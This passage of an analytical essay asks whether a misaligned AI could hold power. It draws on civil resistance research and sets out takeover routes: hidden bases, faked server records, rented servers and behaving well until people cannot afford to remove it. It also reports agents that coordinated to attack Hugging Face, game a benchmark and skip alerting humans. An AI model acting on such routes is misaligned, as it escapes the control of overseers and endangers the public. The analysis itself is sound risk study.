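Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, saying that the book misreported some results in favour of its argument and that the data give no clear basis for believing that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. That August they published a working paper, which Chenoweth lists as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, and the dispute is still open.

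According to the encyclopaedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that the data leave out unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, that was pivotal in some revolutions. In their reply, *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin disagree with parts of his case but accept that he raises valuable points. Serbia's campaign against Milošević is hard to classify. Stephan and Chenoweth list it as a nonviolent success, and it was overwhelmingly peaceful, with very few deaths, but part of the crowd fought the police, broke into parliament and set fire to it. If a little rioting helped convince the police that Milošević was finished, counting the campaign as nonviolent gives peaceful methods too much credit.

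The most important doubt about the theory of pillars concerns the order of events. Protest may cause soldiers to defect, but signs of disloyalty among soldiers may also bring out protesters who would otherwise have stayed at home, and a lost war or a collapsing economy can cause both. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, in its peak year, and counted any defection up to its end. They say this permits only tentative claims about cause. Their data don't distinguish a colonel who changed sides when the ruler had already lost from one whose refusal decided the outcome. Detailed histories can sometimes establish the order. In Belgrade, Ulemek made his promise after strikes and an election but before the largest crowd gathered.

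These criticisms are about which tactics best remove cooperation, so they don't affect the basic claim that rulers need it from some people. For estimating how hard it is to hold power, how often rulers survive mass refusal matters more than the comparison with armed rebellion, and the critics' findings tend to make survival look more common.

### The 3.5% figure

After the book came out, Chenoweth looked at each campaign's peak size and found that none had failed once it had mobilised 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth presented the finding in a 2013 talk, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. The number became popular with activists as "the 3.5% rule".

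The original claim behind the 3.5% rule was only that movements which mobilised at least 3.5% of the population went on to win. Chenoweth (2024) says in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that most successful movements never reached that size. People often state the rule backwards. For example, a Harvard Kennedy School profile of Chenoweth describes it as the observation that most successful movements mobilised at least 3.5% of the population.

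Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency, because Bahrain's uprising of 2011 failed with more than 6% of the population taking part. The blogger jeltzz, reviewing *Why Civil Resistance Works*, names Brunei in 1962 as another exception. Mongolia's democracy movement of 1989–90, by contrast, succeeded with less than 1%.

The protests in Bahrain failed. The ruling family is Sunni, and most of the protesters were Shia. The security forces were largely Sunni and included many foreign recruits, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more forces. Few of these men had relatives among the protesters or expected to live under a government the protesters might form.

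High turnout may be a result of approaching victory as well as a cause of it. Joining a protest is safer once the government looks likely to fall, so the largest crowds may gather when the ruler's pillars of support are already weakening. An organiser who brought out 3.5% of the population against a ruler with a fully loyal army would have little reason to expect the usual success.

### Why success has become rarer

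Civil resistance became the most common form of revolutionary campaign and then began to fail more often. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* (2020). More recently, Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reported that governments have defeated about 90% of mass pro-democracy movements since 2010. That figure covers a narrower kind of movement, so it does not necessarily show a further decline.

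Some of the drop in success rates may come from how researchers count campaigns. The original dataset treated any campaign still ongoing at the end of the period as a failure. If later versions do the same, recent success rates will look lower than they eventually turn out to be. Still, a change this large is unlikely to be only an artefact, and the success rate of violent campaigns has fallen even more steeply than that of nonviolent ones. Rulers seem to have become harder to remove by any kind of mass opposition.

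In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the population, compared with 1.3% for campaigns since 2010. Movements have also come to rely on street demonstrations, which are quicker to organise than strikes but put less pressure on the ruler. On Harvard's PolicyCast, Chenoweth said there is no evidence that protests succeed without other methods of resistance.

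If governments have learned from past revolutions, the average for the whole twentieth century overstates the threat that resistance would pose to a new usurper. A ruler today can watch a movement form online, arrest its organisers early and avoid the televised massacres that once turned soldiers against their commanders.

### Simulating pressure on the pillars

Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks (2022), in *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy*, used a computer simulation to study why some small movements win and some huge ones lose. They placed civilians, activists, police and pillars on a 40-by-40 grid. Each reacts only to events within four squares. They tuned the model to match 110 real campaigns between 1945 and 2014.

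A civilian joins the resistance when

G × P > f + C.

Here G is the civilian's grievance, P is peer pressure from protesters nearby, C is the expected cost of joining, and f is a fixed reluctance, set at 0.0706. Grievance is the person's hardship multiplied by one minus the government's legitimacy, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time the police kill a protester, legitimacy falls by 1% of its current value.

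The model represents backfire by having killings reduce the government's legitimacy, which can lead a civilian to join. A civilian with a hardship of 0.8, under a government with a legitimacy of 0.7, has a grievance of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If peer pressure is 0.5 and the cost of joining is 0.06, the left side of the formula is 0.12 and the right side is about 0.13, so the civilian stays at home. After 50 killings, legitimacy has dropped to about 0.42 and grievance has risen to about 0.46. The left side is now 0.23, so the civilian joins.

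A pillar defects when the share of protesters among the agents near it exceeds a threshold. If 40 agents are near a pillar and its threshold is 10%, five protesters among them are enough to make it defect, but five protesters scattered at random over the grid would rarely all be near one pillar. The resistance wins when a set proportion of the pillars have defected.

When activists moved at random, the resistance won 48% of the time. It won 68% of the time when they moved towards the nearest pillar and 88% when they sought out the least loyal pillar within range. The difference was largest for tiny movements. When peak turnout was only 0.1% of the population, the chance of success was about 20% with random movement, 50% when activists moved towards the nearest pillar and 85% when they sought out the least loyal one. In very large movements the choice of tactic made little difference, because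 protesters were already near every pillar.

The model assumes part of its conclusion. Its pillars defect only when protesters are close to them, and victory is defined as their defection, so sending protesters to the pillars is bound to help. The model also assumes that protest causes defection, so it cannot show whether this happens in reality. Chenoweth and colleagues note that their simulated government makes no effort to keep its pillars. A real ruler who noticed activists gathering around a wavering general could pay him more or replace him. The model therefore probably exaggerates the size of the advantage, though it offers a plausible reason why Mongolia's small movement could do better than Bahrain's large one.

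*Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025) examines the actions of resistance campaigns and four important pillars in a random sample of periods of democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democracy from within, usually by an elected leader. Civil resistance was associated with better protection of democracy, but it succeeded less often than in campaigns against autocracies. Quiet diplomacy and relationship building did the most to shift pillars' loyalty. Once a pillar had shifted, refusing to cooperate was especially effective.

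This finding fits poorly with a model in which public protest is the only tactic. A judge or a general may be more willing to listen in private than in front of a crowd. But activists may choose private conversations when they know that someone is already wavering, which would make these conversations look more persuasive than they are. An elected leader moving away from democracy would benefit from taking small, often legal steps, so that no single order forces a civil servant to choose whether to keep cooperating.

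### Rulers who do not need the people they oppress

In a 1994 article, *Nonviolence and the Case of the Extremely Ruthless Opponent*, the peace researcher Ralph Summy argued that the success of civil resistance depends mainly on whether the ruler needs the people who refuse to cooperate, and much less on the ruler's mercy. He was answering the common objection that civil resistance works only against opponents with a conscience, and that Gandhi's methods would therefore have failed against Hitler. Even a cruel ruler who needs miners has to bargain with them or find some way to make them dig, whereas strikes by a group the ruler has no use for can be ignored indefinitely, even by a milder ruler.

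On this view, nonviolence is least effective for people whose labour, taxes or obedience the ruler does not want. If he wants only their land, a strike would not hurt him, and their departure would suit him.

Milošević's career is a good test of civil resistance, because two populations tried it against him. When Serbia took direct control of Kosovo around 1990, it dismissed tens of thousands of ethnic Albanians from public jobs. For most of the decade the Albanians, about nine tenths of Kosovo's people, boycotted Serbian institutions and ran their own schools and clinics. This was among the most complete withdrawals of cooperation anywhere, but it hardly hurt Milošević, because his government had already decided to manage without them. Their boycott of elections even helped his party win seats in Kosovo with very few votes. He lost control of the province only in 1999, after an armed insurgency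 and 78 days of NATO bombing. He lost power the following year, when Serbian voters, miners and policemen, whose cooperation he needed, refused to give it.

Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, proposed a way around this problem in a 1989 book on Israel and Palestine. He thought that nonviolence works poorly across a great social distance, where the oppressor barely regards the victims as human. But the victims may be able to influence people socially closer to the oppressor, and those people may influence others closer still, until the pressure reaches someone the ruler relies on. Galtung called this a great chain of nonviolence.

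An example shows how the chain can create leverage. Suppose a persecuted minority pays only 2% of a country's taxes but accounts for 30% of sales at firms that pay half the taxes. Refusing to pay tax would cost the ruler 2% of his revenue. If the minority boycotted the firms completely and their taxes fell in proportion to their sales, he would lose 15%. The firms' owners also have access to ministers that the minority lacks.

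Something like this happened in South Africa in the 1980s, when black residents of the townships boycotted white-owned shops and the owners pressed the apartheid government to relieve the economic strain. In an interview with Epicenter, Chenoweth stresses how much preparation this took, since organisers had to make sure that the townships had enough food and other necessities, and even provided for Christmas presents. F. W. de Klerk, a reformist, became president in 1989, and the negotiations that followed led to free elections. But not all of the pressure came through intermediaries such as the shop owners. South Africa's mines and factories depended directly on black workers, and the country also faced foreign sanctions, a debt crisis and an armed opposition.

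A harder case comes from Berlin in early 1943. The Gestapo had detained nearly 2,000 Jews, most of them men with non-Jewish wives, in a building on Rosenstrasse. The wives and other relatives gathered outside and kept returning for about a week, and the regime released nearly all the prisoners. The historian Nathan Stoltzfus credits the protest, arguing that the regime depended on the morale of German civilians and did not want to shoot German women in the middle of its capital. Wolf Gruner, also a historian, argues that the regime had not planned to deport these particular prisoners then. If Stoltzfus is right, people whom the regime wanted to destroy survived because it needed their non-Jewish relatives, whom most Jews in Germany did not have.

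*Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) gives some statistical support to both Summy and Galtung. Campaigns made up only of politically excluded ethnic groups succeeded less often than campaigns made up only of privileged ones. Excluded groups still did better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones. Their lower success rate would make sense if rulers depend less on them, but greater prejudice among the soldiers facing them would have the same effect.

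Galtung's chain also has to hold at every link. Kosovo's Albanians won sympathy abroad during their years of peaceful resistance, but few Serbs with influence over Milošević took up their cause. If pressure has to pass through three groups, and each has an independent 60% chance of passing it on, it reaches the ruler only about 22% of the time. The ruler can try to break the chain by segregating the victims, censoring news about them or punishing anyone who speaks up for them. The chain must also end with people whose refusal to cooperate would hurt the ruler, and there might be no such people if he had machines in place of soldiers, clerks and miners.

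## What a misaligned AI would have to hold, and against whom

Human rulers spend effort and resources to stay in power because other people can remove them or make their position worthless. The counterargument's fourth premise is that a misaligned AI would be in the same situation as a human usurper. We can test this by asking which of the people who made power hard for human rulers to keep could also make it hard for an AI to keep.

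Five things have made it hard for human usurpers to hold power. Officials, soldiers and workers can refuse to carry out orders, as Berlin's civil servants did during the Kapp Putsch. Rivals inside the regime can take it over, as Traoré did in Burkina Faso. Armed opponents can make territory ungovernable, as they have in much of Myanmar. Outside powers can invade, as the Allies did in occupied France. Most rulers also want what the population produces, which limits how many people they can kill, imprison or drive away.

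What a misaligned AI would have to hold, and against whom, depends largely on whether it still needs human labour. AI systems are self-sufficient if they have enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

| Source of the holding cost | While the AI needs human labour | Once the AI is self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| People who can refuse | Yes: power workers, technicians, chip makers, and any soldiers or officials acting for it | Mostly no |
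| Rivals inside the regime | Yes: human allies, other AI systems and perhaps its own copies | Yes, but only other AI systems and copies |
| Armed opponents | Yes, and it cannot fight them in ways that wreck the economy it relies on | Yes, while armed humans survive, but it need only spare its own machines |
| Outside powers | Yes: every state it does not control, with whatever AI those states have | Yes, until it has disarmed or taken over all of them |
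| Need for what the population produces | Yes: electricity, fuel, chips and spare parts | No, but its own machines must produce these things |

An AI that didn't need people would avoid the two costs that civil resistance exploits but would still face the other three. The fourth premise is therefore largely true of an AI that depends on people but only partly true of a self-sufficient one. An AI would probably become self-sufficient gradually. It might still need chip engineers long after it had stopped needing clerks, in which case only the engineers could still hurt it by refusing to cooperate.

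### Four things an AI might try to keep

An AI that seized power would not have to govern anyone. Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose power to AI. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter and company. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. An AI could cause one of these without the others, and what it would have to hold depends on what it wanted.

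An AI that ruled openly would most closely resemble a human usurper. It would give orders to people who knew the orders came from it, and would need enough people or machines to enforce them. While it depended on human labour, it would face all five costs. It might also provoke more resistance than a foreign army does, since people in every country could see it as an outsider. Bales notes that AI systems could have the ability to control people without ever using it. The AI would then avoid daily enforcement, but would still have to keep that ability.

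Ruling through a human front takes less than ruling openly. A president or chief executive gives the orders, and an AI decides what they are. Officials can go on obeying a superior they recognise, as French officials did under Vichy. The AI has to keep the front cooperative and in office, and keep its own role hidden or at least deniable, so it takes on some of the ordinary risks of human politics. If the front faces the removal rate of about 0.09 a year that Zhu's figures imply for coup leaders, he has a 41% chance of lasting ten years. An AI with three such fronts in different countries would have a 79% chance that at least one lasted, if their fates were independent. They might not be, because exposing one would start a search for the others. The front also knows the AI's role, and may decide that the AI is the ally he most needs to remove.

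A more modest aim for a misaligned AI would be to control only the computers it runs on and their power supply. It would then need no tax offices, courts or police, and people could go on governing themselves. It would have to keep its sites intact, keep electricity and spare parts coming, and prevent or deter attacks. Only the people who supplied it could hurt it by refusing to cooperate, but armed opponents and outside powers would be as much of a threat as they would be to an AI that governed people.

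An AI that eliminated humans would no longer have to hold power against them. The human part of the removal rate would fall to zero, but rival AI systems could still remove it. The seizure itself would also be far harder. The AI would have to reach people in bunkers, on submarines and on remote islands, or at least leave too few of them to threaten it. It would have to be self-sufficient first. If it misjudged this, its power stations and factories would stop soon after their staff died, and nobody would be left to restart them.

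These aims could also be stages of one plan. An AI might begin with a few secure computers, work through human fronts while it built more computers, and rule openly once it no longer needed the fronts. The evidence from coups and occupations is most relevant to open rule, which an AI would have the least reason to try first.

### A base safe from human interference

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the best-known case that an AI could avoid governing people until it was strong enough to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it.

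He begins with their numbers. Developing (training) an AI system takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that went into training could then run copies for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the United States armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on how to run more copies on each one.

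Most of these copies would behave well at first, because that would lead humans to install more of them. Meanwhile, they would look for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them. Copies working inside a company might fake the records of what its servers were doing, or a government might offer protection in return for help. From this base the AIs would make money, recruit more people and develop weapons until they could overpower everyone else. Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a few computers might not prevent this, because a single system that escaped could rent servers and copy itself.

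If this is right, an AI could avoid most of the difficulties that defeated Kapp and weakened Myanmar's generals, because it would not need a population to obey it when it was weakest. But it would have to hold the base, and Karnofsky concedes this is difficult. If people realised what the AIs were doing, they could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are.

An AI that depended on large data centres would be in the position a government usually has in an insurgency. It would have to guard every transformer, cooling plant, cable and fuel delivery, while its human opponents chose where to strike. The AI could gain the insurgent's advantage by hiding, for example on rented servers scattered among those of thousands of ordinary customers. Humans would then have to work out which customers were fronts before they could attack. Karnofsky expects AIs to use several sites, some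 on hardware whose owners suspect nothing.

If an AI has 20 hidden sites and humans have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, there is still an 88% chance that at least one survives.

 If only one small site survived, the AI would lose its power, because the site could run only a tiny fraction of the copies that made it dangerous. Like an exiled leader, though, it could wait and try again.

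Hardware also wears out. If 10% of an AI's chips failed every year and it could not replace them, it would have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. That rate is illustrative, but any steady rate would eventually have the same effect. An AI under siege would struggle to replace its chips, because few companies can make advanced ones, and they rely on equipment and materials from many countries. An AI that nobody suspected could have its human allies order more. The need for new chips therefore restricts an AI mainly if it becomes openly hostile before it can make its own. Electricity would run out much sooner than chips if humans could cut the supply.

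The longer the AI needs the base's protection, the less likely it is to survive. If humans had a continuous 30% yearly rate of finding and destroying the base, an AI that needed one year to become self-sufficient would have a 74% chance of surviving that long, and one that needed five years would have a 22% chance.

Karnofsky thinks humans might hesitate to attack an AI's well-defended base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. But most small countries are safe partly because nobody has much to gain by destroying them. Governments that understood that the base threatened everyone would have a strong motive to attack it despite heavy losses. Karnofsky answers that the scale of the threat could stay ambiguous until it was too late. His scenario, which he calls speculative, therefore depends more on concealment than on the base's physical strength.

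### Why copies might be more loyal than officers

Karnofsky's scenario also depends on the AIs staying on the same side. Human juntas often split, which Svolik explains by the fact that nobody can enforce the bargains between a dictator and his allies. Copies of one AI might not need such bargains. If they all want the same state of the world, none of them has a reason to care which copy is in charge. They have no families to enrich, and a copy that shuts down loses nothing it cares about as long as others carry on the work.

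Copies of an AI might also predict one another more easily than human officers can. In Baker and colleagues' model of coups, officers with as much to lose as to gain join a coup only if half of them would be enough to overthrow the regime, because none of them knows how many others will join. Copies that knew they would all make the same choice could act against any regime that they were strong enough to overthrow together.

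Both arguments depend on what the goals are about. Two copies that each want a high score for themselves can be rivals even though their goals are worded the same, like two officers who both want to be president. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that an agent might value other agents only as a means to its own ends. In that case, similarity between agents would help mainly by making them more likely to share goals and coordinate easily. According to the paper, it is also unclear whether AI agents will draw a strict line between themselves and others. A copy that regarded every other copy as itself would not consider it generous to sacrifice its own run for them.

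Experiments so far give little support to the idea that copies of an AI automatically know what the others will do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simple games where both players receive the same reward. In one, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner Bob sees the animal too. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

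The players have never agreed what the light means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and collect a guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, which worked when it played both roles. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the natural one.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, and coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but now removed it in only about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. A partner who guesses is right half the time, so the pair averages zero. GPT-5.2 behaved as if its copies shared a convention when they had none. The newer models in the study showed no consistent improvement.

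In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents tried to hit a target number without seeing one another's guesses. Some agents running Qwen3 noticed that the group was swinging back and forth but could not work out how to respond.

Communication makes a large difference. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation. One could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, and the other that the digits of 659838 add up to 39, but each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. The agents shared a scratchpad that looked private to each of them, and neither was told that other agents existed.

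Two researchers built separate versions of this experiment. When the agents shared a scratchpad, both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but they never did when their scratchpads were private. A small change in the instructions could also prevent coordination. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed a clause telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries fell from all 50 to 1. The agents used information that others had left behind, but this doesn't show that they meant to cooperate, and they had no reason to betray anyone. An AI plotting against humans would presumably try to set up a communication channel, so the shared-scratchpad results are probably the better guide to what copies could do.

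### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

A much larger case of coordination occurred by accident during tests at OpenAI. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

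OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which they had to break into test software through a specified flaw. They were supposed to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the benchmark would score them.

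Around 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told them to form a group, but they divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. An agent whose budget was running low passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the others. METR did not notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. A few considered alerting humans, but none did.

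The attack spread much as a successful coup does. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%. Evidence that the attack could work brought in most of the rest, which is the effect coup plotters hope a radio announcement will have on officers. However, the agents did not risk execution by joining, so the speed at which they joined is not directly comparable with that of officers in a coup.

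This is strong evidence that copies can organise themselves on a large scale when they have a way to communicate and a common problem, but much weaker evidence that they would stay loyal when their interests conflicted. One agent's success at the benchmark did not reduce another's, so they had no spoils to divide. Many of those who volunteered for risky experiments believed that they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off, and apparently gave in after another agent urged it to keep its promise. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, which could explain some of their helpfulness.

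Their discipline was uneven too. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. Another complained that someone had changed shared files it had asked others to leave alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. One agent judged the attack malicious and took no part in it.

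The agents also shared a mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required, but believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI did not run. Officers with different backgrounds are less likely to all make the same mistake.

The incident provides little evidence about holding power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to rule anything. A large share of them stopped running at once early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. METR's investigation did not cover whether the same agents would do something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called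 the incident a major warning shot. That seems fair as a judgement about seizing power, since a group that formed in days broke into a real company.

### Why machine loyalty might be unreliable

An AI ruler whose forces consisted of its own copies could face fewer small mutinies than a general would, but a higher risk of losing the entire force at once. If 1,000 officers each have an independent 1% chance of turning against the ruler, about ten will do so, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. With 1,000 copies that always reach the same conclusion, a 1% chance of turning means a 1% chance that all of them turn and a 99% chance that none do.

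Opponents could exploit the similarity between copies, because a false message, piece of evidence or argument that turned one copy might turn every copy that received it. Anyone who captured the computers could also retrain the copies on them, which would change their loyalty faster than any human rebel has been able to change a soldier's. The impersonation in July was accidental, but a forger could attempt one deliberately. An AI could protect itself with signatures, guarded hardware and checks on its copies, all of which would add to its cost of holding power. It could also vary its copies so that they would be less likely to all turn at once, but different copies might develop different aims, which would bring back the risk of ordinary rivalry.

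### More capable successors

An AI in power would also face a risk from further progress in AI. It would have reason to build a more capable successor, because otherwise a rival might build one first. But it would then have to make sure that the successor had the intended goals, a problem its own developers had failed to solve. If it failed too, it would have created its most dangerous rival, much as al-Bakr did by letting Saddam Hussein gather power.

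The risk accumulates over generations. If each successor has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the goals have a 60% chance of surviving ten replacements. If each successor has a 99% chance, the goals have a 90% chance of surviving all ten.

An AI would have some advantages over an ageing dictator in handling succession. It could run more copies of itself instead of training something new, make small changes and test each one, or keep the successor on computers it controlled. It might also be better than humans at instilling goals. If it cared only about some result in the world, it would lose nothing by handing over to a successor that wanted the same result. A dictator who steps aside for his heir usually gives up the power he was trying to keep. An AI that could not trust any successor might still choose to stay as it was, and would then have to stop everybody else from making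 progress.

### Rival AIs and the humans who use them

Several companies and governments have advanced AI, but Karnofsky argues that this doesn't ensure other systems would remove one that seized power. If AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, he argues, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with humans, regardless of how many owners they have.

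The conclusion follows if AI systems coordinate, but systems from different developers could have goals that conflict with one another as much as with ours. An AI that expected another AI to dominate after a takeover might do better by helping humans. According to Bales, whether AI systems would cooperate to seize power depends partly on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer an alliance, and whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. Humans could offer a great deal now because they control nearly all the hardware and electricity, but they would have less to offer as AIs came to control more of these resources.

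Hayler and colleagues found that different models adopt conflicting conventions, which slightly supports the expectation of rivalry. But their players could not talk to each other, as plotting AIs probably could. In July, instances of two different models worked together on the same message board, although both models came from OpenAI and had the same kind of task.

Humans would probably need AI help to find a hidden base or to understand what thousands of agents were doing. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and said the work would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time they had. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators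 found no specific case of it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

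## Dependence that makes removal too costly

Human rulers use money, force and concessions to keep their risk of removal low. An AI might get similar protection if people came to depend on it. Dependence here means that people could remove the AI but would lose more by doing so than they expect to lose by leaving it in place.

### When removal stops being worthwhile

Let C be what people lose by removing the AI: the value of its work, less whatever a substitute can provide, plus the disruption of changing over. Let q be the probability, in their judgement, that the AI will do serious harm if it stays, and let L be the size of that harm. If removal would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

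C < q × L.

Suppose one AI runs a country's power grid, hospitals and payments. Removing it would cost $10 billion when it is new, and that cost grows by 40% a year as the staff who knew the old methods leave. Nobody suspects anything until investigators find a worrying record. Everyone then puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 5%, so the expected loss from keeping the AI is $50 billion. If they find the record after three years, removal costs about $27 billion and people switch the AI off. If they find it after five years, removal costs about $54 billion and people leave the AI running, although the evidence and the danger are the same.

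A more deeply embedded AI can also do more damage. If L grows by 10% a year, keeping the AI becomes cheaper than removing it only after seven years, when removal costs about $105 billion and the expected loss from keeping it is about $97 billion. If L grew as fast as C, removal would always be cheaper.

The possible harm from a takeover is also far greater than $1,000 billion. If L were 100 times larger, even a 0.1% chance of disaster would mean an expected loss of $100 billion, enough to justify removal after five years. Dependence therefore protects an AI mainly if people think a takeover is extremely unlikely. An AI that intends to take over would thus have good reason to behave well while people's reliance on it grew.

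The decision may also be split among many people. Suppose 100 firms use the AI, dropping it would cost each of them 2, and keeping it exposes them to a combined expected loss of 500. If they all dropped it, they would pay 200 to avoid an expected loss of 500. But a firm that drops it alone pays 2, and if that cuts the total risk by a hundredth, its share of the benefit is only 0.05. So every firm may keep the AI, even though they would be better off if they all dropped it.

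Dependence differs from loyalty and fear, which can also keep a ruler or an AI in power. A loyal supporter would want the AI to stay even if removing it did no harm. A frightened opponent leaves it alone because it might retaliate. Someone who depends on it may dislike it and expect no retaliation but still need what it provides, as hospital managers may detest a software supplier but be unable to run the wards without its software. A good substitute would end the dependence at once but wouldn't change anyone's loyalty or fear.

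### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI planning to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do, they argue, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought to run, which they think may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

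Firms need people both as workers and as customers. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what firms produce. Competition would drive this change, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop learning to do work that AI could soon do, which would make the change harder to reverse.

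Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. This cultural safeguard would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on most stories, news and arguments.

States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators some reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated security forces would need its citizens even less.

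Trouble in one system can spread to the others. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour more AI. A government can replace lost wages with a public income, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose power at least in relative terms, so that they may be prosperous but decide little. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

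This process would raise C and take away people's means of insisting on removal. By Summy's argument, a ruler can ignore a strike by people he doesn't need, and here that could come to include almost everyone. A misaligned AI could benefit from this process without causing it. The process could also begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may already drift from human values.

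Heavy reliance on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. For example, voters in a country that has depended on imported oil for decades can still remove their government.

### Would the owners of AI lose power too?

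The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, starts from the fact that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital. If they earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Since few people own much capital, the likely result is a small and extremely powerful elite, which is a serious danger but leaves some humans in charge.

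Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so this answer depends more on the state. Owners may also have little say over income that is nominally theirs. His example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not give up their powers peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after conflicts with Parliament. The history shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but the English crown lost much of its power through force.

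The same critic doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. Kulveit thinks an institution's AI would serve the institution, whose nominal head often serves it more than controls it. The critic asks why such leaders wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. Nobody has yet explained in detail how they would fail to. The argument that leaders would lose power is more convincing if AI systems are slightly misaligned, too honest to plot against their owners but not fully committed to their owners' interests. The critic grants that this version is coherent, but guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

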